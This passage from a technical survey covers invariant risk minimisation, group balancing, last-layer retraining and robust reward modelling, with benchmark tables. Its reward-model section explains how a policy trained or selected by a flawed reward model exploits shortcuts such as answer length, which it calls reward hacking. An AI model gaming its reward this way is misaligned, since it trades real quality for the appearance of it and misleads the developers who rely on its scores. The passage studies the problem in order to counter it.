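By this count, two environments are enough for the single shortcut in the example if the loss suits classification. With the logistic loss, the best multiplier for the weights (1, 3) is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8 in A and 2 × 2.5/10 = 0.5 in B, so this model does incur a penalty.

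Adding a second shortcut brings the problem back. Suppose x₂ has strength 1 in A and 0.5 in B, while x₃ has strength 0.5 in A and 1 in B. Each shortcut's strength varies, but their sum is 1.5y plus noise of variance 2 in both environments, so it looks stable. A model that uses only this sum has an accuracy of Φ(1.5/√2) = 85.6%, compared with 84.1% for the intended feature. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If both shortcuts reverse, the model's accuracy falls to 14.4%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such shortcut-only models exist under fairly mild conditions when there are too few environments. They expect this shortage to be normal, since complex data may contain far more unstable features than there are environments to train on.

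Their result for nonlinear models is even more pessimistic. They construct a model that uses only the intended features on inputs resembling those from the training environments, and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all other inputs. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut dimensions grows, so the penalty does almost nothing to rule it out. In a new environment far enough from the old ones, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the shortcuts reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time.

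This proves that such a model exists, but training a neural network may not find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the model can tell them apart. Photographs taken with very different cameras might meet this condition, but the two training environments of Colored MNIST do not, because they contain the same kinds of images in different proportions.

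### What the gradient penalty does not check

IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling a model's outputs would help, which is weaker than the original condition. Kamath and colleagues show the difference on a simplified Colored MNIST, in which digit and colour are each +1 or −1. The digit agrees with the label 90% of the time. The colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, so this time the digit is the better evidence.

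With a very large λ and squared error, IRMv1 selects a model that outputs 0.96 when digit and colour both indicate +1 and 0.29 when only the digit does. The original condition rules this model out because, among inputs with an output of 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. IRMv1 allows it because, in each environment, the output is slightly too high when digit and colour agree and too low when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the slope that IRMv1 measures.

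When the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the IRMv1 model's average loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the model that satisfies the original condition. So here IRMv1 increased reliance on the shortcut. The higher loss reflects worse confidence rather than lower accuracy, because all three models still give the answer that the digit indicates.

More environments would not have prevented this. With two-valued features, the slope is a linear function of how often the colour agrees with the label, so if the slope is zero in two environments, it is zero in all of them. A third environment helped in the example with bell-curve noise because the equation there was quadratic. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training.

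They also found that requiring exact invariance can fail when the data change slightly. In one example with three environments, the strict linear version of IRM works when given the true probabilities. When they changed these by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, it returned a model that outputs zero for every input. A developer therefore needs a λ large enough for a small penalty to matter, but not so large that chance differences between the environments dominate training.

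### Benchmarks with natural environments

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training. Both researchers had worked on the original IRM paper. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image data sets, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding out one environment for testing, and gave every method the same network, data augmentation and number of attempts to find good settings.

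No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. IRM scored 66.0% and ordinary training 67.0% when the researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training environments. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on the four data sets where they made that comparison. They suspect that their larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and they note that earlier methods might improve with the same changes.

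*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark of image and text data with shifts that occur in practice, such as satellite images from later years than the training images. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM had no consistent advantage on this benchmark either.

More recent work has not overturned these findings. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the same pattern in later tests on data that stay spread across many devices or institutions. It also cites a 2024 proof that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally improve on ordinary training's worst-case error. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 83.5% for IRM and 85.5% for ordinary training on PACS, one of the DomainBed data sets, but these figures appear to come from the 2021 version of DomainBed rather than a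 new test.

### Choosing settings without OOD data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method of this kind is incomplete without a way to choose its settings. They compared three ways. The first uses held-out data from the training environments. The second trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. The third uses data from the test environment, which a developer would not normally have. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST, averaged over the three environments with each used in turn as the test environment, and accuracy on all seven data sets.

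| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven, ordinary | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training environment left out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST, but only when the researchers used test data to choose the settings. Its small lead in the overall average came entirely from that data set. On the other six, with settings chosen the same way, ordinary training averaged about 71% and IRM 69%.

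Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments favours too small a value, as it did with the explanation losses. In environments A and B of the worked example, the ordinarily trained model averages 89.2% accuracy and the intended model 84.1%. Holding out a whole environment is not much better when there are only two, because IRM then has no second environment to compare with the first. Using colour also still improves accuracy in the held-out environment if colour predicts the label in the same direction there.

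Choosing models by loss instead of accuracy brings a further difficulty, because two models can have nearly the same loss when only one of them is right. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, gives an example from two-way classification. A model that gives the correct answer 51% probability classifies correctly with a log loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 49% classifies incorrectly with a log loss of 0.71. Lopez-Paz also cites work showing that selection by likelihood can favour the less accurate model on out-of-distribution data.

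A developer can avoid these problems by obtaining a small labelled set in which the suspected shortcut fails. This loses some of IRM's appeal, since collecting such a set usually requires knowing the shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask why one would not simply train on the new data. They make the same point about the benchmarks, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label some.

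### Planted shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues got much better results with IRM in the nine text-classification experiments described in the first section. They kept a small pretrained language model (DistilBERT) fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. They used two training environments, and the strength of the planted shortcut differed between them. The table gives accuracy after they reversed the shortcut.

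| Source of the shortcut | Data set | Ordinary | IRMv1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces it | Book reviews | 11.7% | 67.2% | 55.5 |
| | News topics | 41.7% | 79.8% | 38.1 |
| | Film genres | 14.7% | 72.8% | 58.1 |
| Common cause | Book reviews | 50.1% | 63.8% | 13.7 |
| | News topics | 24.4% | 69.9% | 45.5 |
| | Film genres | 62.2% | 69.1% | 6.9 |
| Selection of examples | Book reviews | 54.4% | 72.1% | 17.7 |
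| | News topics | 75.6% | 83.6% | 8.0 |
| | Film genres | 20.9% | 70.1% | 49.2 |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data. When the shortcut was equally strong in both environments, IRM had no difference to exploit and behaved like ordinary training. Its accuracy tended to rise as the difference between the environments grew.

The researchers set λ at 100 after comparing four values on OOD data. This choice probably made little difference to the conclusion about shortcuts that the label produces, because with a fifth of the labels corrupted, as in the table, IRM beat ordinary training by more than 30 points at all four values. The results for shortcuts that come from common causes are less certain. In the search for λ, ordinary training beat IRM on these shortcuts for every data set and noise level, by 2 to 5 points at λ = 100, although the researchers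 write that IRM won consistently.

In the film-genre task, the label causes the input, so the researchers kept the genres equally common in all environments. Otherwise, the best classifier would have differed between environments even for a model that used only the intended evidence, and the IRM condition would have penalized that model.

### Gender in biographies and actors in reviews

Their next experiment used a correlation that already existed in the data. From about 397,000 short biographies, they made ten tasks in which a model had to distinguish a mostly male occupation from a mostly female one. They sampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other belonged to the majority gender for their occupation. In the test data, everyone belonged to the minority gender.

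IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% and improved it on all ten tasks. The gain was largest for professors and psychologists, at 57 points. For DJs and paralegals it was 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13 over three runs. Accuracy for attorneys and paralegals rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing between two equally common occupations. On average, IRM helped more when the two occupations were similar, because ordinarily trained models relied more on gender in those cases.

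The correlation between gender and occupation was real, but the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to make a model more likely to rely on it. Without this change, the vocabulary of each occupation is so informative that gender adds little. In a separate task with six occupations, ordinary training reached 70.6% accuracy with gender reversed, and only a quarter of the model's answers followed the misleading cue.

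The actor-name test used film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman for positive reviews or Adam Sandler for negative ones. The name matched the review's opinion every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested on three versions of each review: unchanged, with the matching name, and with the misleading name.

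| Model | Unchanged | Matching name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM reduced the effect of the names but lost about four points on unchanged reviews. Averaged over all three versions, it scored 70.4%, compared with 73.9% for ordinary training. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, gave 74.5% on average but left most of the names' effect in place.

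The average drop caused by a misleading name fell from 18.6 points to 4.9, but this average combines two opposite effects. With λ = 100, putting Morgan Freeman's name in negative reviews still lowered accuracy on them by 14.8 points, while putting Adam Sandler's name in positive reviews raised accuracy on them by 5.1 points. The penalty had reversed the model's response to Sandler but left much of its response to Freeman. The researchers suggest that the pretrained language model already associated the two names with different things, so a single penalty affected them unequally. With λ = 75, the response to Sandler was almost zero, but Freeman's name still lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

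### Why IRM helps in some tests and not in others

The main difference between the two bodies of evidence is what changes from one environment to the next. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in every DomainBed data set except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a drawing of a dog is still labeled as a dog. If no shortcut's link to the label changes between environments, the penalty has nothing to remove. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism of DomainBed and WILDS, whose tests mostly do not reverse a correlation that held in training. Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted that ordinary training would do well when people label images by looking at them, because the relation between image and label is then much the same in every environment.

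Grunenwald and colleagues describe the clearest evidence, a study by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) that tested IRM on natural language inference and changed only the environments. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text. It helped more when Dranker and colleagues built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. But building them required knowing the bias, and IRM was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

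The shortcut must also help predict the labels in a way that the intended evidence doesn't. Grunenwald and colleagues ensured this by corrupting labels. When they left the labels clean, ordinary training scored 80.7% after the reversal and IRM scored 73.3% on the news articles with a shortcut produced by the label. IRM still scored higher on the other two data sets, but by a smaller margin than with corrupted labels. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found much the same with hospital data, where methods of this kind beat ordinary training significantly only when the shortcut was extremely strong. Even then, they did far worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

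Model size is another difference. A setup with two environments, one planted shortcut and a linear classifier comes close to the conditions under which Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM works. A large network trained end to end can fit every training label, memorising the exceptions to a shortcut if necessary. Its squared error is then zero in every environment, and rescaling its output cannot reduce that error, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero whatever evidence the network uses. Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully trained language models to future work.

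*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that nobody had adapted these methods to text-generating language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Its method builds environments from groups of logically equivalent problems, because ordinary reasoning data is not already divided into useful environments.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method differs across benchmarks built around known shortcuts, and that some of these benchmarks are not valid tests. A developer is better off examining the environments at hand. One check, which follows directly from the definition of IRM, is to train a model in the ordinary way, group held-out examples by the model's output, and compare the average label in each group across environments.

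If the averages match, IRM has no difference to correct. Either the model uses no shortcut or the shortcut is equally strong everywhere, and this check does not distinguish between these cases. If the averages differ, some of the evidence is unstable, although different label frequencies can produce the same result. The check needs a lot of data. In the worked example, the best multipliers for the ordinary model were 0.98 and 1.03, and distinguishing them reliably takes more than a thousand examples from each environment.

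## Balancing groups and retraining the last layer

IRM needs only environment labels. If each example is also labeled with its *group*, meaning its combination of class and shortcut value, training can directly remove the correlation between the two. A common test is Waterbirds, a set of images made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

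In a variant of the two-feature example, the intended feature x₁ is still y plus noise, but the shortcut z is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on 90% of examples. Ordinary training puts a weight of 0.26 on x₁ and 0.59 on z. The model is right on 99.9% of examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 11.1% where it doesn't, or 91.1% on average. If all four groups count equally in training, z no longer predicts the label, the weights become 0.5 and 0, and accuracy is 84.1% in every group.

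### Training on the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO)* minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If θ stands for the model's parameters, it solves

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g).

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm for this. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and multiplies each example's loss by its group's weight. In the example above, it would also arrive at the weights 0.5 and 0. The trained model doesn't need group labels for new inputs.

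Group DRO at first helped large neural networks little or not at all. If a network memorises the exceptions to a shortcut, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, there is almost no loss left to correct. The IRM penalty has the same problem. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group.

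They then increased the penalty on large network weights to a thousand times its usual strength, so that the network could no longer fit all the training data. Group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8% because it kept average accuracy high at the expense of the rare group. Group DRO did about as well, at 88.3%, when they stopped training early instead.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, gives small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that noisy examples in small groups can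 still mislead group DRO early in training, and therefore keeps the group weights equal at first.

### Discarding data until the groups are equal

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested a much simpler method. They discarded examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this left 224 of 4,795 images, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%.

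Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. When the researchers removed early stopping and the strong weight penalty, subsampling lost an average of 1.5 points over four data sets, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for sampling the small groups more often. Giving rare examples extra weight has little effect once a network has memorised them, whereas subsampling removes the examples that made the shortcut useful.

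The exception was MNLI, where the shortcut is a negation in the hypothesis. Group DRO scored 78.0% on the worst group, while subsampling scored 68.9%. Negations appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, but equalising the six groups discards over 95% of them. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that removing such a mild shortcut was not worth losing that much data.

### Guessing the groups from a first model's errors

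Labelling the shortcut on every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by training a first model briefly and collecting the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. They assume that a briefly trained model mostly follows the shortcut, so it errs on the examples where the shortcut fails.

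On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. That group made up only 19.1% of the errors, but this was far above its 1.2% share of the training data. Replacing every error with a random example from the same group barely changed the result (86.0% instead of 86.7%), so the benefit came from the mix of groups rather than the particular images.

The method still needs group labels on a validation set to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A small validation set can be enough. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images gave 86.9%, though half as many gave 76.0%. The first model must also make enough mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their CivilComments tests because BERT got only about 3% of the examples wrong.

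### Refitting only the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers have extracted from the input. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, change only these weights. Their method, *Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)*, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data, without group labels.
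2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set in which every group is equally common.

The researchers took the balanced set from validation data that the network had not trained on, because reusing training data worked less well. The set is small compared with the number of features, so they added a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They also averaged the weights learned from ten random balanced subsets. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune.

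The table gives worst-group accuracy on ResNet-50, a small image network by current standards. The results date from 2019 to 2022, although *SAGE* (2026) still compares a new method with several of them. The "retuned" columns come from Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings for each method.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Waterbirds, retuned | CelebA, retuned |
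|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None (validation when retuned) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | – | – |

DFR did about as well as group DRO with far fewer group labels. Its average accuracy was lower than ordinary training's (94.2% versus 98.1% on Waterbirds).

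The specialised methods look less impressive in the retuned results. A wider search raised ordinary training on CelebA to 79.7%, above Just Train Twice. That search relied on group labels in the validation set, and without them every method in that study lost an average of 10 to 24 points across four data sets. Anyone with such labels should therefore use them to tune an ordinary model first, then check how much a specialised method adds.

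### Learned features with the wrong weights

DFR can work only if ordinary training has already produced features for the intended evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. One network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% with ordinary backgrounds to 93.7% with grey ones. For another network, trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

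These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and may have learned to recognise birds there. A second experiment used networks without this pretraining. Each image had an easy digit (0 or 1) in its top half and a harder picture below, such as a coat or a dress. The lower picture always determined the label, and the digit was the shortcut. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still identify the coats and dresses from the frozen features with high accuracy.

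In the worked example, these networks compute both x₁ and z but give z too much weight. A model can therefore have poor accuracy on a rare group even if it has learned the intended evidence.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer helps by varying the group balance in both stages. Retraining helped substantially only when the second stage was better balanced than the first. Retraining on held-out data with the same imbalance did not help. A retrained last layer did about as well as a whole network trained with the same balance, most clearly on CivilComments. This supports the view that the frozen features were already good enough, at least for ResNet-50 and BERT on these benchmarks.

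### When new weights are not enough

If the last layer received only the sum x₁ + z, no choice of weights could separate x₁ from z. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar failure when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the lower picture was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. Training then did little to teach the network the difference between cars and trucks. If the digit was wrong on just 1% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the difference almost completely.

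Retraining the last layer can be harder to make work on text. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer for language inference, using their automatically found groups, accuracy on MNLI fell by 3.4 points and robustness did not improve. They suggest that the relevant patterns of sentence structure are spread across the three labels in a way that a new last layer cannot reweight. The same method had worked best of all on CivilComments.

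Retraining the last layer may also correct only part of a model's preference. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on an object's texture when texture and shape conflict, and an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The original network already had features for shape, but full training evidently produced better ones.

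### Larger language models

The evidence from larger models is less direct. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with group DRO and with a modified version of it. Both reduced validation loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the modified version reduced it for all nine groups. But the groups were label categories, not combinations of label and shortcut, so the result doesn't show that the model relied less on a shortcut.

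*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) studied diagnoses by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Changing one word for the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to all 16 diseases. The researchers applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers to see which answer each one favoured. In one common pattern, the preference for an answer grew stronger from layer to layer. For most of the wrong answers with this pattern, the intermediate layers had favoured the correct answer.

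The method strengthens or opposes the model's internal preference depending on how that preference develops, and leaves unclear cases alone. It corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. This resembles the finding that models learn the right features but weight them badly. However, a layer's preference for the correct answer doesn't show which evidence produced it.

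### Compressing the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tried to remove shortcuts from language models after fine-tuning, without retraining. For each weight matrix they computed the update,

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base),

and split it by singular value decomposition into simple components ordered from largest to smallest. They kept the largest components, deleted the rest and added the compressed update back to the base weights. Their hypothesis is that the largest components serve the task and the smaller ones, the "tail", serve the shortcut.

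They fully fine-tuned three models of 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters on four tasks: toxic comments, language inference, duplicate questions and fact checking. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that break it. In each of the 12 combinations of model and task, some level of compression reduced the gap while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The reductions ranged from 23% to 68%, and the best setting kept only 5 to 20% of the components. The abstract reports a reduction of up to fivefold, but 68% is only about threefold.

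On the toxic comments, keeping the smallest components or a random selection worked less well. LoRA, which restricts the update to a few components from the start, did not produce the same benefit.

Compression may instead help by partly restoring the base model, which had never learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii created an extreme case by adding a marker to every negative film review in the training data. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker and scored 51% on balanced reviews, whereas the base model scored 88%. Keeping 5% of the components brought accuracy back to 87%, but only by undoing the fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the same effect may account for part of the gains on the natural tasks.

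The compression uses no group labels, but they chose its strength by measuring the gap on balanced validation data, which requires those labels. They also reported the best reductions on that data, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Missing groups and other shortcuts

Balancing is impossible if a combination, such as waterbirds on land, never occurs in the data, because there are no examples to weight more heavily. DFR makes this easier to fix because someone can collect the missing examples for just the small second set. However, that set can be very small. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest group in one data set had 93 examples, which left 372 for refitting the last layer.

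Balancing the data for one shortcut also leaves the others in place. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced a classifier's reliance on backgrounds but saw only a small gain on ImageNet-R, whose images differ from ordinary photographs mainly in ways other than background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

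Balancing the groups for one shortcut can even increase reliance on another. Suppose the example has a second shortcut, v, which agrees with the label 80% of the time, independently of z within each label. Ordinary training gives v a weight of 0.22. Balancing the groups for z raises this to 0.37, because z no longer helps to predict the label.

| | Before balancing z | After balancing z |
|---|---|---|
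| Weight on x₁ | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Weight on z | 0.51 | 0 |
| Weight on v | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Answers that change when v is reversed | 5% | 45% |
| Accuracy where v is misleading | 89% | 52% |

The percentages are for data in which z still agrees with the label 90% of the time. Worst-group accuracy for z would rise, so it would not reveal the new problem. Balancing both shortcuts takes eight groups, and balancing ten such shortcuts would take 2,048, many of which would probably be empty in real data.

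## Training reward models and judges to prefer answers for the right reasons

Balancing groups becomes impractical when there are many possible shortcuts, as there are for reward models. The answers a reward model scores differ in length, formatting, tone and confidence as well as in quality. The reward model's errors also affect another language model, called the *policy*, because developers use the scores to train the policy or to choose among its answers.

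### Learning a score from comparisons

Each training example is a question Q with two answers, one of which a person preferred. In the standard *Bradley-Terry model*, the reward model gives each answer a score s, and the probability that a person prefers A₁ to A₂ is

P(A₁ preferred to A₂) = σ(s(Q, A₁) − s(Q, A₂))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A lead of 1 in score corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)). This loss depends on which answer the person preferred but not on why.

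The two-feature example from the first section applies here. Let y be +1 if the person preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. Let x₁ be the difference in quality between the answers and x₂ the difference in length, each equal to y plus noise. The probability that the person preferred the first answer is then σ(2x₁ + 2x₂), so the best-fitting score is 2 × quality + 2 × length.

Selecting answers by this score favors longer ones. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and length vary independently among the answers, each with standard deviation 1. Picking the best of 32 by quality alone would give an answer 2.07 standard deviations better than average. Picking by the score above gives an answer only 1.46 standard deviations better than average, and also 1.46 longer. Reinforcement learning can take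 this form of reward hacking further, because the policy can learn to write longer answers than any in the reward model's training data.

Developers who know which shortcut a reward model takes can counteract it by training the model on edited comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length, jargon and vagueness correlated with human preferences in the training data, and fine-tuned reward models on pairs of answers edited to teach the opposite preference. The mismatch between model and human preferences fell by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, but by only 3.4% for length. Length may be harder to correct because people sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer.

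### Crome: editing quality and changing the question

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to remove shortcuts without naming them. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of comparison to the human ones:

1. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as accuracy or conciseness.
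2. It rewrites a rejected answer to improve one attribute, or a preferred answer to make one attribute worse. The better version gets the "preferred" label.
3. The method then takes pairs of answers, both original and edited, and places them under an unrelated question. It labels these pairs as ties.
4. A reward model trained only on the human comparisons scores the new pairs. Crome keeps those that this model gets wrong or is unsure about.

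In one tie, two answers about the themes of a play by John Fletcher appear under a question about programming for two types of serial port. Neither answer is any use, so quality gives no reason to prefer one. If the reward model still scores one higher, the difference must come from something else, such as length or style. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest, at 0.69, when d = 0, and rises to 1.13 when d = 2. (The full formula in the preprint has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences.)

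The ties also help keep the model from learning to reward length. Making an answer more accurate often makes it longer, so a model trained on the edited pairs alone could learn to prefer longer answers. When the same pair appears under an unrelated question, it is labeled a tie even though one answer is still longer, so length no longer predicts the label.

However, a reward model could satisfy every tie and still rely on shortcuts, by giving all irrelevant answers the same low score and rewarding length among relevant ones. The quality edits discourage this only where they separate quality from length. They also have the same diversity problem as counterfactually augmented data, because a language model may keep making the same few kinds of improvement.

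Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, the error from training on edited pairs grows only logarithmically with the number of shortcuts. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a quality attribute never changes a shortcut, so it does not cover an edit that changes an answer's accuracy and also makes it longer.

### What Crome improved

The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and compared Crome with ordinary training and RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method. RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench makes changes that should not affect the choice, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The table gives accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B. Pairwise models read both answers together instead of scoring each separately.

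| Model | UltraFeedback (familiar) | RewardBench | Safety part | Hard chat part | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 71.1% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 61.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 65.7% |
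| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 84.1% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

The preprint's abstract reports gains of up to 5.4% on average and 13.2% on safety. The conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.3% and 12.4%, which match the pairwise gains over RRM in the table. Crome beat RRM on safety in all six comparisons, which covered three base models and both kinds of reward model, but lost on hard chat questions in three of them. On familiar data, Crome was slightly less accurate than either alternative.

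On reWordBench, the pairwise Crome model did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but much of this advantage reflects its higher accuracy before the changes. By the researchers' measure, Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy when the changes were made, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome's choices therefore still depended heavily on features that should not matter.

The language model that writes the edits also affects the results. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead of Gemini, the pairwise model's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. So part of Crome's benefit probably comes from what the stronger model has learned about what makes a good answer. The ties also help, since every version with ties or similar neutral pairs did better than one with quality edits alone.

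For best-of-N selection, Gemma-2-9B wrote answers to 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared the answers that different reward models picked.

| Answers to choose from | Crome's pick better | Ordinary model's pick better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

Crome won about twice as often as it lost at every N. Its win rate rose because there were fewer ties, so these figures do not show that its advantage grows as rarer shortcuts appear among the candidates. GPT-4 may also share some of the shortcuts.

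On harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, the answer that Crome picked from 32 complied with the request 39.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary reward model. The answers picked by the two models refused harmless prompts about equally often. When Crome had only two answers to choose from, its pick complied with harmful requests 32.2% of the time. Choosing from more answers led to less safe picks with every reward model tested.

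### CausalRM: separating relevant from irrelevant features

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that changes the reward model's structure instead of its data. A language model first turns the question and answer into a list of numbers. An encoder then splits this list into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, and only the relevant part affects the score.

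Three additional training terms control the split. One limits how much information each part can hold. Another requires that h can be reconstructed from the two parts together, so the model cannot discard what it doesn't use. The third trains the encoder to defeat an adversary, a small network that tries to predict people's preferences from the irrelevant part.

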